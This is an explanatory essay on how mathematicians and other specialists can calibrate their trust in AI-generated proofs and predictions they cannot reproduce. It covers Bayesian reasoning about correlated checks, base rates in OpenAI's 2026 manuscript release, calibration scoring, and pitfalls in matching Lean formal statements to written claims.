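# How Experts Can Calibrate Their Trust in AI Results They Cannot Reproduce

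## What it means to accept a result you cannot reproduce

Specialists in mathematics, chemistry and computer security now have to accept or reject artificial intelligence (AI) results that they could not have produced themselves, such as proofs of theorems, predictions that a certain compound will form, and reports that a piece of software has a flaw. For example, a mathematician has to decide whether to cite the theorem, and a chemist has to decide whether to spend limited laboratory time on the compound. Part of the problem is old, because scientists have always used findings that they did not check. Philosophers were writing about that practice, and about proofs by computer, decades before AI systems could do research.

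On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of results, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributed them to an "internal frontier model", which the company had not released at the time. Mathematicians could read the manuscripts, and many of the proofs came with a version that a computer could check, but nobody outside the company could run the model on the same problems. Some mathematicians doubted that they could build on the findings without such access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

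### Rerunning, finding, checking and understanding

A specialist who "cannot reproduce" a result may lack any of several abilities, and the remedy depends on which one is missing.

Rerunning a result means giving the same system the same task again, which requires access to the model, the prompt and enough money for the computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only ten of the October proofs came with their prompts. A week earlier, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the mathematicians' advisory group AGMAI, had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time taken and estimated cost for every result. Rerunning matters less for a proof than for a prediction, because a bad proof is still bad if the system writes it twice. For a prediction, rerunning can help show whether the system gives a steady answer or someone picked one answer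 out of many.

Finding a result again means reaching it without the system. Checking means establishing that a given result is right. Understanding means knowing why it holds, which steps matter most and what would happen if the assumptions changed. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) expect mathematicians to meet more and more proofs produced in ways unrelated to the reasoning that people need to discover and understand them. Checking and understanding can each happen without the other. A student can verify every line of a long calculation with no idea why it works, and an expert who sees the whole strategy can still miss a wrong sign.

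### When checking is easier than finding

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that the number 2^67 − 1 is not prime, by a method that gave no hint of its factors. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented them:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Cole reportedly said the search had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone can do the multiplication with pencil and paper in a few minutes, without having to judge Cole's method or his honesty. Computers have widened the gap between finding factors and checking them. When six researchers factored a 250-digit number in 2020, they used the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, but a laptop can confirm their answer in a fraction of a second.

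The two factors are a certificate, which is extra information that comes with a result and lets someone check it without finding it again. A certificate proves only a specific claim. Cole's multiplication shows that the big number has factors, but not that those factors are prime. Proving that each factor is prime takes a separate certificate, and in 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime number has a short one.

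A claim that something exists can usually be certified by the thing itself, such as a factor, a route through a network or an input that makes a program crash. A claim that something doesn't exist, such as a shorter route or an input that breaks the program, is harder to certify because there is usually no single object to show. Prime numbers are an exception, since a short certificate can show that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself. For such claims in general, nobody has found certificates that are always short, and most computer scientists expect that none exist. A complete proof will do, since a reader or a machine can check it line by line, but it may be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples with a computer proof that filled about 200 terabytes.

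Most of the October mathematics is the harder kind to check. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 per cent, and most of the rest are general proofs. Even a counterexample in modern mathematics may be an object whose properties take many pages to prove.

Predictions about the physical world have no certificate in this sense. If a model predicts that a new compound will be stable at room temperature, no further output from the model can settle whether it is, so a chemist has to make the compound.

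### Scientists already depend on work they cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) considers a person, A, who has done an inquiry and has evidence for its result, and a second person, B, who believes the result without having that evidence. Hardwig argues that B's belief is rational if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for it. He thinks this holds even if B could never learn to do the inquiry, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. He defends this view by arguing that under a stricter rule, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, because each person could check a smaller share of it.

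He then argues that experts are in B's position too. His example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, on particles that carry a property called charm. It belonged to a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five regional groups went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that counted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team had reached a given number in their own paper. All were experimentalists, and none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Researchers depend on others in the same way, on a smaller scale, whenever they cite a source for a premise. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* notes that mathematicians cannot verify every result their new work needs, so they rely on authors they know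 and journals they trust.

Hardwig gives two possible answers to whether anybody knows the result of the charm experiment. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without full understanding, or the community knows the result but no single member does.

He held that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, and show only that A knows what he is talking about. Many epistemologists disagree, and count testimony as an ordinary kind of evidence. The dispute matters little to someone who has to put a probability on a claim, because if A is right nine times in ten, A's word should change the probability B assigns.

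Hardwig also says that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, a condition that matters more for AI. AGMAI has separate recommendations for papers "not yet understood by anybody", which covers cases where even the people who prompted the system cannot follow its argument. A mathematician who accepts such a result on a company's word is deferring to people who are themselves deferring to a machine. A proof assistant (software, such as Lean, that checks a proof step by step once someone has written it as code) may provide an end to the chain, but that end would also be a machine.

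### Opaque processes and the four-colour theorem

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, raised this problem earlier about computer simulations, such as climate models, which have far too many steps for anyone to follow. *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that bears on whether its results are justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of this, given the kind of creature they are. Large AI models are opaque in at least the first sense, because an engineer can print out every number inside one and still not learn why it gave a particular answer.

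Humphreys's definition of opacity concerns the process, and an opaque process can still produce a fully checkable result. Multiplying Cole's factors would confirm them no matter how he had found them. Opacity matters most when a result has no certificate and the case for believing it depends on how it was produced, as with a climate projection or a predicted compound.

The four-colour theorem raised the same issue in mathematics. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by assuming that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest such map. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 small arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that a map containing any of these arrangements could not be the smallest,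 because one could always turn a four-colouring of a smaller map into a four-colouring of the larger one. So no map needs five colours. The second part of the proof took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody has checked it by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changes what "proof" means. Earlier proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could look over the whole proof and see that it worked. This one depended on a computer having run its program correctly, which is a claim about the physical world. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius named Simon that they write "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. An appeal to the computer has the same form, in Tymoczko's view, except that people have good grounds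 for thinking computers reliable.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused being a proof with being recognisable as one. Teller argued that surveyability concerns recognition, that it varies from reader to reader, and that mathematicians have always extended it with aids such as paper. On his view, the computer gave mathematicians a new means of checking proofs but did not change the concept of proof. His reply seems right about the concept, but it does not refute Tymoczko's practical point that confidence in the theorem could be no higher than confidence in the program and the machine. Mathematicians acted as though they agreed with that point. A second team published a simpler computer proof in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner checked the whole argument with a proof assistant.

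An AI-written proof in ordinary prose is nearly the reverse of Appel and Haken's case. They wrote their program themselves and could explain what each part was for, but its output was too long to read. A specialist could in principle read most of the pages in the October manuscripts, but nobody can explain how the model came up with them. In that respect, the model is more like Simon than the 1976 computer was.

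### What is different when the source is an AI

Volume is the most obvious difference. Hardwig's 99 physicists produced one short paper, while OpenAI put out 722 manuscripts in a day. Reviewers already had little spare capacity. Klowden and Tao observe that papers in some fields now run past a hundred pages, and that only the most prominent results always get a careful line-by-line check.

When nobody checks a proof closely, mathematicians rely on what Klowden and Tao call smell, the impression an experienced reader forms before working through the steps. This has worked fairly well because human authors with poor judgement usually leave visible signs of it. An AI model learns to produce text that resembles correct proofs, so its argument can look flawless and still contain a gross mistake, such as treating all odd numbers as prime, the example Klowden and Tao give. They were describing the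 systems of early 2026. The models behind the autumn's results are much stronger, but they still make errors that are hard to notice. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the October release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on.

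A human author also has a career to lose. AGMAI describes a custom in which authors understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it, and those with an important result travel to give talks and answer questions. This gives colleagues some reason to trust the result, since a person who would suffer from a mistake has reason to look for it first. A model has no such stake. The company that runs it has a reputation to protect, and OpenAI corrected its error within a day, but a company also gains from impressive announcements, and its staff may be unable to tell whether a given proof is right.

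A mathematician's record builds up over decades and belongs to one person, while an AI system's record can be spread across versions. The results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, came from an internal version of a model called Astra. On 28 August the company began to train a new internal model, and by 21 September that model had resolved more than 100 open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. A reviewer who had spent the summer learning where one version tends to go wrong could not assume that the next would fail in the same places. The new version might be better overall and still make new kinds of mistakes.

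### Trust and reliance

Calibrated trust is confidence that matches how often similar results, backed by similar evidence, turn out to be right. Suppose a chemist gives each of 100 predicted compounds a 70 per cent chance of forming. If about 70 form, her trust was calibrated. If only 40 form, she trusted the predictions too much. If 95 form, she trusted them too little and may have passed over good candidates.

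The phrase "of this kind" in the definition is hard to apply. A single theorem is either true or false and has no frequency, so the specialist has to choose a group of comparable results. "Proofs by AI" is too broad to be much use. "Proofs in this subfield, by this version of this model, that one referee has read" fits better, but may contain only four cases. Good judgement also requires distinguishing claims that are likely to be true from those that aren't. Someone who gave every claim the same probability, equal to the share of all claims that are true, could be perfectly calibrated and still have no idea which ones to accept.

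Reliance is acting on a result, as distinct from believing it. It depends on the possible gains and losses as well as the result's probability of being right, so two people who are equally confident in a result can be right to act differently. If a result has probability p of being right, and acting on it gains b if it is right and loses c if it is wrong, then acting is better on average when p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p > c / (b + c). Suppose two people both think a new theorem about a cipher is 90 per cent likely to be right. A mathematician who would use it to choose what to work on next week stands to gain or lose about a week, so her threshold is 50 per cent and she should go ahead. An engineer who would redesign a bank's encryption around it might lose 99 times what he could gain, so his threshold is 99 per cent and he should wait or pay for another check.

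Four kinds of evidence can raise or lower that confidence. In formal verification, a proof assistant checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. In refereeing, qualified people read the argument and look for mistakes. Replication means getting the same finding again from a new experiment or an independent run. Reputation is what a source's past record and interests suggest about its next claim, and it is often all a reader has when a result first appears.

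## How far a passed check should raise your confidence

A passed check is evidence that a result is right only to the extent that the check would have caught a wrong one. A referee who approves every paper gives readers no reason to believe any of them, however carefully he reads. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a pass should raise your confidence.

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is right with the chance that it is wrong. A claim with a 20 per cent chance of being right has odds of 1 to 4. A check's false-pass rate is the share of wrong results that it accepts. Its likelihood ratio is the share of right results that it accepts, divided by the false-pass rate. After a pass:

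new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being right before it is checked. The check accepts 95 per cent of right results and 5 per cent of wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio is 19. A pass raises the odds from 1:4 to 19:4, a probability of 19/23, or about 83 per cent.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 2,000 such claims, 400 are right and 1,600 are wrong. The check accepts 380 of the right ones and 80 of the wrong ones, so 380 of the 460 accepted claims are right. The check errs 5 per cent of the time, but 17 per cent of the claims that pass are wrong because wrong claims outnumbered right ones four to one before the check.

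A failed check lowers the odds in the same way. This check rejects 5 per cent of right results and 95 per cent of wrong ones, so a failure divides the odds by 19 and leaves the claim with about a 1 per cent chance of being right. A failure counts for much less if the check often rejects right results. For Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's October manuscripts, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". How much that should lower a reader's confidence depends on how often the model rejects correct proofs that are too hard for it to follow.

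A strong enough check can justify confidence in a claim that otherwise looks hopeless. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to millions of lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, and experts could not understand the outline he posted with it. One of them told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) that the Lean version was the only reason to take the proof seriously. Suppose someone who had read only the outline put the chance that the proof was correct at 1 in 1,000. A pass from the check in the invented example would raise that to just under 2 per cent, while a pass from a check with a likelihood ratio of 100,000 would raise it to 99 per cent.

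False-pass rates are hard to find, and easy to confuse with the share of accepted results that are wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers took theorems from 50 papers, rewrote them in the language of a proof assistant and reviewed the results by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. So at least 22 per cent of the statements that passed human review were wrong, but we can't calculate the reviewers' false-pass rate without knowing how many wrong statements they had caught. If they had caught 99, they let through 11 out of 110, or 10 per cent, and if they had caught none, the rate was 100 per cent. To measure it, someone has to give the reviewers statements already known to be wrong and count how many they accept.

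### Checks that miss the same errors

Suppose the claim in the invented example passes a second check that is as good as the first. If the checks are independent, a wrong result that passed the first is no more likely than any other wrong result to pass the second. The odds that the claim is right therefore rise by another factor of 19, to 361 to 4, and confidence rises to about 99 per cent.

Suppose that the second check accepts half of the wrong results that survived the first. It still accepts 95 per cent of right ones, so its likelihood ratio at this stage is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and confidence rises to only 90 per cent. The table follows the same 2,000 claims.

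| Checks passed | Right claims left | Wrong claims left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,600 | 20% |
| One | 380 | 80 | 83% |
| Two, independent | 361 | 4 | 99% |
| Two, correlated | 361 | 40 | 90% |

Correlation between the checks leaves ten times as many wrong claims among those accepted. If those 40 wrong claims contain a kind of mistake that no check of this type can detect, repeating the check will not remove them, and confidence will never rise above about 90 per cent.

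A weaker check that misses different errors can therefore raise your confidence more than a second run of a strong one. A check that accepts 80 per cent of right results and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a likelihood ratio of only 4. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, a pass raises your confidence in the claim from 83 to 95 per cent.

Checks are likely to share errors when they share a source. Two referees may both trust the same faulty lemma in a standard textbook, and two AI reviewers may have been trained on much the same text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript in which Q. Tang, working with AI, tried to prove that two ways of constructing a basis in representation theory produce the same basis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, and Codex, the company's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify, a tool that uses large AI models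 to referee papers, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof again. All the reviews that found nothing came from OpenAI's systems, as did the draft. OSVerify is also built on AI models, so how a reviewer works may matter as much as who or what the reviewer is. However, this is a case study and may show the tool at its best.

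The same work reports that twelve rounds of AI checks found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for over 55 years. The checks used two Claude models and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. If each round had been an independent check with a likelihood ratio of 19, the twelve passes would raise a claim from a probability of 20 per cent to odds of more than 500 trillion to 1. That is too much confidence to have in an early draft, and the calculation produces it by assuming independence. Running the checks separately does not make their errors independent.

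### Estimating a base rate from OpenAI's October release

The example's starting figure of 20 per cent was invented. In practice, the figure should come from a base rate, the share of comparable claims that proved right. OpenAI's release of October 2026 is an obvious place to look for one, since it contains hundreds of results from a single model.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot, and published results in 372 families. So roughly 9 per cent of the problems led to something OpenAI chose to publish, although one family may cover several problems. A reader of one manuscript needs a different figure, the share of published results that are right, which could be far higher.

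An earlier test shows that the share of problems a model solves can differ widely from the share of claimed solutions that hold up. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a set of unpublished research questions that eleven mathematicians had drawn from their own work, and shared the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, leaving at least five that were probably right, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The model therefore solved about half the problems, while about five in six of OpenAI's claims held up. Ten problems are too few to estimate either rate precisely, and the October model was much stronger.

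A company changes the base rate when it chooses which results to publish, because the choice is itself a check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model attempts 4,000 problems and gets 400 right. If the company published every attempt, the base rate would be 10 per cent. If it published only what passed the check from the first example, it would publish 380 right results and 180 wrong ones, and the base rate would be 68 per cent. A reader who starts from 68 per cent and reruns the company's check should gain almost no confidence from a pass, since every published result has already passed it. Multiplying the odds by 19 again would count the same evidence twice.

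Selection can also lower the base rate. A faulty argument can appear to settle a famous problem as easily as an obscure one, but correct proofs of famous problems are rarer. Suppose that a model produces a convincing but wrong proof for 2 per cent of the problems it tries. If it tries 1,000 ordinary problems and solves 200, it also produces 20 wrong proofs, so 91 per cent of its apparent proofs are right. If it tries 100 famous problems and solves one, it also produces two wrong proofs, so only one of the three is right. A company that announced only the proofs of famous problems would be wrong much more often than its model's overall performance suggests.

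A reader of the October manuscripts can at least separate those with a Lean proof from those without. According to the repository's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The two groups should have different error rates, though a Lean file is little help if it leaves out the main theorem.

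### Why withdrawals undercount errors

Within a week of the release, Information Age reported that several papers had been retracted or amended. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reported that, as of 16 October, the collection held 719 manuscripts, still in 372 families, after OpenAI withdrew three. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation would put $15 million in money and resources into helping mathematicians assess AI-produced work. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

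The withdrawal of three manuscripts out of 722, or 0.4 per cent, does not show that the rest are right. A faulty manuscript is withdrawn only if someone reads it closely, notices the fault and persuades the company that a correction would not be enough. In an invented example, if readers closely examined a tenth of the manuscripts in the first days and caught 60 per cent of the serious errors in them, they would have found 6 per cent of all the serious errors, or about one in 17. The real withdrawals are too few to estimate from, and they count as one discovery because all three came from the same sign error.

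Experts rarely read the proofs closely at first. In mid-October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singled out one of the release's best-known results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, because human experts had worked through the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Some of the manuscripts put readers off. Lee's article quotes a senior mathematician who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Errors in a paper like that could go unnoticed for a long time.

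A count of withdrawals also depends on how errors are defined. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. The success rate was therefore zero out of eleven if a proof must be free of serious mistakes as written, and eleven out of eleven if only its main conclusion must stand. A mathematician who wants to cite the theorem needs the second figure, while one who plans to reuse a step from the middle of the proof needs the first.

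### When the odds justify relying on a result

Whether 83 or 90 per cent is enough depends on what the specialist plans to do with the result. Relying on a result brings a net gain on average when its probability of being right is above c / (b + c), where b is the gain if it is right and c is the loss if it is wrong. Equivalently, the odds of it being right must be better than c to b.

The threshold can be very low when a result takes little effort to try and its use can be reversed. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the October families for lemmas and techniques that others might reuse, and left their validity for later study. Suppose a number theorist tries one of these lemmas on a problem of her own. If it is true, it saves her 20 days, and if it is false, she loses two days before she notices. Her threshold is 2/22, or 9 per cent, so a claim with a 20 per cent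 chance of being true is worth trying before anyone has checked it.

She should also be slow to run checks at this stage. Suppose the lemma has passed one check and she is 83 per cent confident in it. Failing a second, independent check would bring her confidence back to 20 per cent, which is still above her threshold for trying the lemma. Since she would try it whatever the result, the second check has no value for this decision. The check becomes useful when she wants to publish a theorem that depends on the lemma, because if the lemma is wrong, other people may build on her mistake.

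Relying on a result requires much more evidence when the decision can't be reversed. Suppose a manufacturer wants to build a faster cipher into a satellite, relying on a new proof that the cipher is secure. Nobody can replace the hardware after launch. The faster cipher would save $1 million, and a broken one would cost $200 million. The threshold for relying on the proof is therefore 200/201, or about 99.5 per cent, which is odds of 200 to 1.

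The manufacturer can work out how much evidence it needs by dividing its target odds by its starting odds. To get from 1 to 4 up to 200 to 1, it needs a combined likelihood ratio of 800. Two independent checks with a ratio of 19 each give 361, which is not enough, and three give 6,859. The two correlated checks from the earlier example give only 36. A firm that treated them as independent would think it had almost half the ratio it needed, when it had less than a twentieth.

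The formula compares relying on a result with doing without it, and leaves out a third option, waiting, which is often available. A specialist loses little by waiting when other people are already examining the result and its benefits will still be available next year. The formula also treats one large loss as equal to many small ones with the same total. A manufacturer that would go bankrupt if a single satellite failed should therefore set its threshold above 99.5 per cent.

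### Scoring past judgements

This arithmetic depends on probabilities someone has to estimate, and a specialist can test her own estimates by keeping a record. Before the answer is known for each AI result she judges, she writes down how likely she thinks the result is to be right. Once enough answers have come in, she groups her judgements by stated confidence and checks how often the results in each group were right. The calibration table below does this for 60 invented judgements.

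| Stated confidence | Claims | Proved right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

Her doubts were well founded, but she was too sure of the claims she liked best. The bottom row is the strongest evidence of this. If her 95 per cent judgements were right 95 per cent of the time, the chance of her getting 16 or fewer out of 20 would be less than 2 per cent. The row above it could easily be bad luck, since someone who is right 80 per cent of the time will get 14 or fewer out of 20 about one time in five.

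The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, sums up such a record in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 per cent gives 0.25. A claim stated at 95 per cent adds 0.0025 to the total before averaging if it is right, and about 0.90 if it is wrong.

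The specialist's score is 0.201. Someone who gave every claim 63 per cent, the overall share that proved right, would have scored 0.232, so she had some ability to tell good claims from bad. If she had said 70 and 80 per cent in the last two groups, in line with how often she was right, her score would have been 0.190.

She can't improve her expected score by misreporting what she believes. If she thinks the probability is p but writes down q, she should expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her choice of q doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Counting correct verdicts lacks this property, because a verdict of "right" earns the same credit whether she is 51 or 99 per cent confident in it.

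The record is only as reliable as the answers used to score it. If she counts a proof as right because nobody has complained about it, she repeats the mistake of treating withdrawals as the full count of errors, and her confidence will look better founded than it is. She can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what will settle each claim, such as a complete formal proof or a referee's line-by-line report, and by leaving unsettled claims unscored. Even then, the settled claims may not be typical, since people tend to check famous results first.

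A personal record is also too short to support very high confidence. Suppose a specialist says she is 99.5 per cent confident in each judgement, the satellite maker's threshold, but is right only 98 per cent of the time. She is wrong four times as often as she thinks, yet she would still have about a 30 per cent chance of making 60 such judgements in a row without an error.

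## Checking that a formal statement says what was claimed

A proof assistant can check a proof millions of lines long, but it certifies only the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's own language. A person still has to compare that statement with the claim. In the proof assistant Lean, a small part of the program called the kernel decides whether a proof follows the rules of logic, and it checks only the code. If the code expresses a different theorem from the one in the paper, a successful check is strong evidence for that other theorem and may be no evidence for the claim.

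Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, puts this comparison first among four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, he gives a short attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n does not equal c^n. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement because it is grammatical. To fix it, the author has to add the condition that a and b are at least 1.

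This mistake would not mislead anyone for long, since Lean would never accept a proof of a false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the author adds the missing condition but accidentally restricts n to multiples of 4. The statement is now true, and it follows from the case n = 4, which Fermat himself proved. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and a careless reader might think this proof could replace Wiles's. Adding an assumption or omitting part of the theorem can have the same effect. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a reviewer should therefore look mainly for ways the statement might be too weak.

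Some of these weaknesses come from Lean's conventions. A Lean function has to return a value for every input, so the libraries supply default values where mathematicians would say there is no answer. For example, the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers is 0. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) use this default to construct a misleading example. They define n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. In their Lean code, n becomes 0 without warning, and Lean accepts a proof of a simple identity about 1/(n + 1). A reader who trusted the code would wrongly conclude that n exists.

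### How to compare the statement with the claim

The reviewer first finds the theorem in the code that is supposed to match the paper's main claim. A large project may contain thousands of theorems, most of them intermediate steps. It helps to restate the main theorem in ordinary language from the code alone before comparing it with the paper, condition by condition.

Next, she traces every definition that the headline theorem uses, and every definition that those depend on, until she reaches ones she already trusts. Many will come from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. She has to read any new definitions in full. She can skip definitions that appear only inside the proof, because a mistake there may break the proof but cannot change what the theorem means.

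She then tests the new definitions on cases where she knows the answer. A definition of "prime" should include 2 and 97 and exclude 1. A definition of the Mathieu group M11, a well-known object in algebra, should give a group with 7,920 members. An AI can write the Lean proofs of these facts, since the kernel will check them. She should also ask for at least one example that satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions, because if none exists, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. A reviewer needs only enough supporting lemmas to be confident that a definition means what its author intended. Joseph Myers distinguishes this from having enough to make the definition convenient for further work in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users.

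For a famous open problem, experts can do most of this checking in advance. Jason Rute, who started the discussion, argues for more "challenge files", in which someone trustworthy writes the formal statement and leaves the proof blank. A tool called Comparator can then check that a submitted proof proves that statement. The file may contain a mistake, but many people can inspect it before anyone has a result to defend. Timothy Chow points out in the same discussion that an ordinary theorem in a preprint is much harder to check, because nobody has written a formal statement of it beforehand and the average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean version matches.

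### The cost of reading a statement

The length of a proof has little to do with the effort of checking its statement. In 2026 Anthropic generated a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, yet a correct statement of the theorem fits on one line and uses only ideas already in Mathlib.

The Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem about the shapes that polynomial equations define, is at the other extreme. Buzzard describes a proposed addition to Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures that uses over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the Hodge conjecture. Mathlib does not yet contain some of the concepts involved, so the author had to build them. Anyone who announces a Lean proof based on that statement will be asking readers to trust those lines as well.

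The classification of finite simple groups falls in between. The theorem lists all the finite groups that don't break down into smaller ones: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formally verified proof in 2026. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. A reviewer who can isolate them has to read only about 2 per cent of the code. But Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

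He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement, by far, is that Axiom's system proved it. If the code defined M11 wrongly, the real M11 would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof could exist. A proof is less likely to reveal a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every group, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be true but worthless. Checking the size of each sporadic group would catch such a mistake.

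Human readers also make mistakes in this comparison, as the 11 faulty statements from the *Annals of Mathematics* showed. AI can help, but it has a mixed record. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues note that Meta relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon found serious faults. Meta had reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book were formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one of these without a fatal error. Newer models are better at this work, but an AI translator and an AI checker may still misread a sentence in the same way. An AI reviewer is most useful when it points to a specific mismatch, because a person can then read the two passages and decide whether they differ.

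### Code that leaves out the main theorem

Sometimes the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all, which is a much cruder problem than a faulty definition. Buzzard counted 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and found this problem in around 38 of them, or 13 per cent. He stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It seems to him that the company published while some of the formalisations were incomplete.

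Buzzard's example is a paper in which OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture in full generality. The conjecture, a question in commutative algebra, had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers an impressive result in itself. Mathematicians can rely on the Lean proof when citing the corollary, but they have to rely on the written argument for Lech's conjecture.

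A label such as "formalised in Lean" is therefore no substitute for reading the headline theorem. Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had yet gone through his questions systematically for many of the other papers, though he had no reason to expect that any of them would fail.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Autoformalization means using AI to translate ordinary written mathematics into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the word covers two quite different tasks. In the first, the AI is given a faithful formal statement and a written proof, and must produce any formal proof that Lean accepts. In the second, it must translate a whole text, including the arguments, without changing the meaning. Lean can confirm that the AI has found a proof, but not that it is the same proof as the one in the text.

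They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

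Such substitutions are likely because the AI keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not check whether the code matches the text. If the text contains a fatal error, the AI can get its code accepted only by departing from the text.

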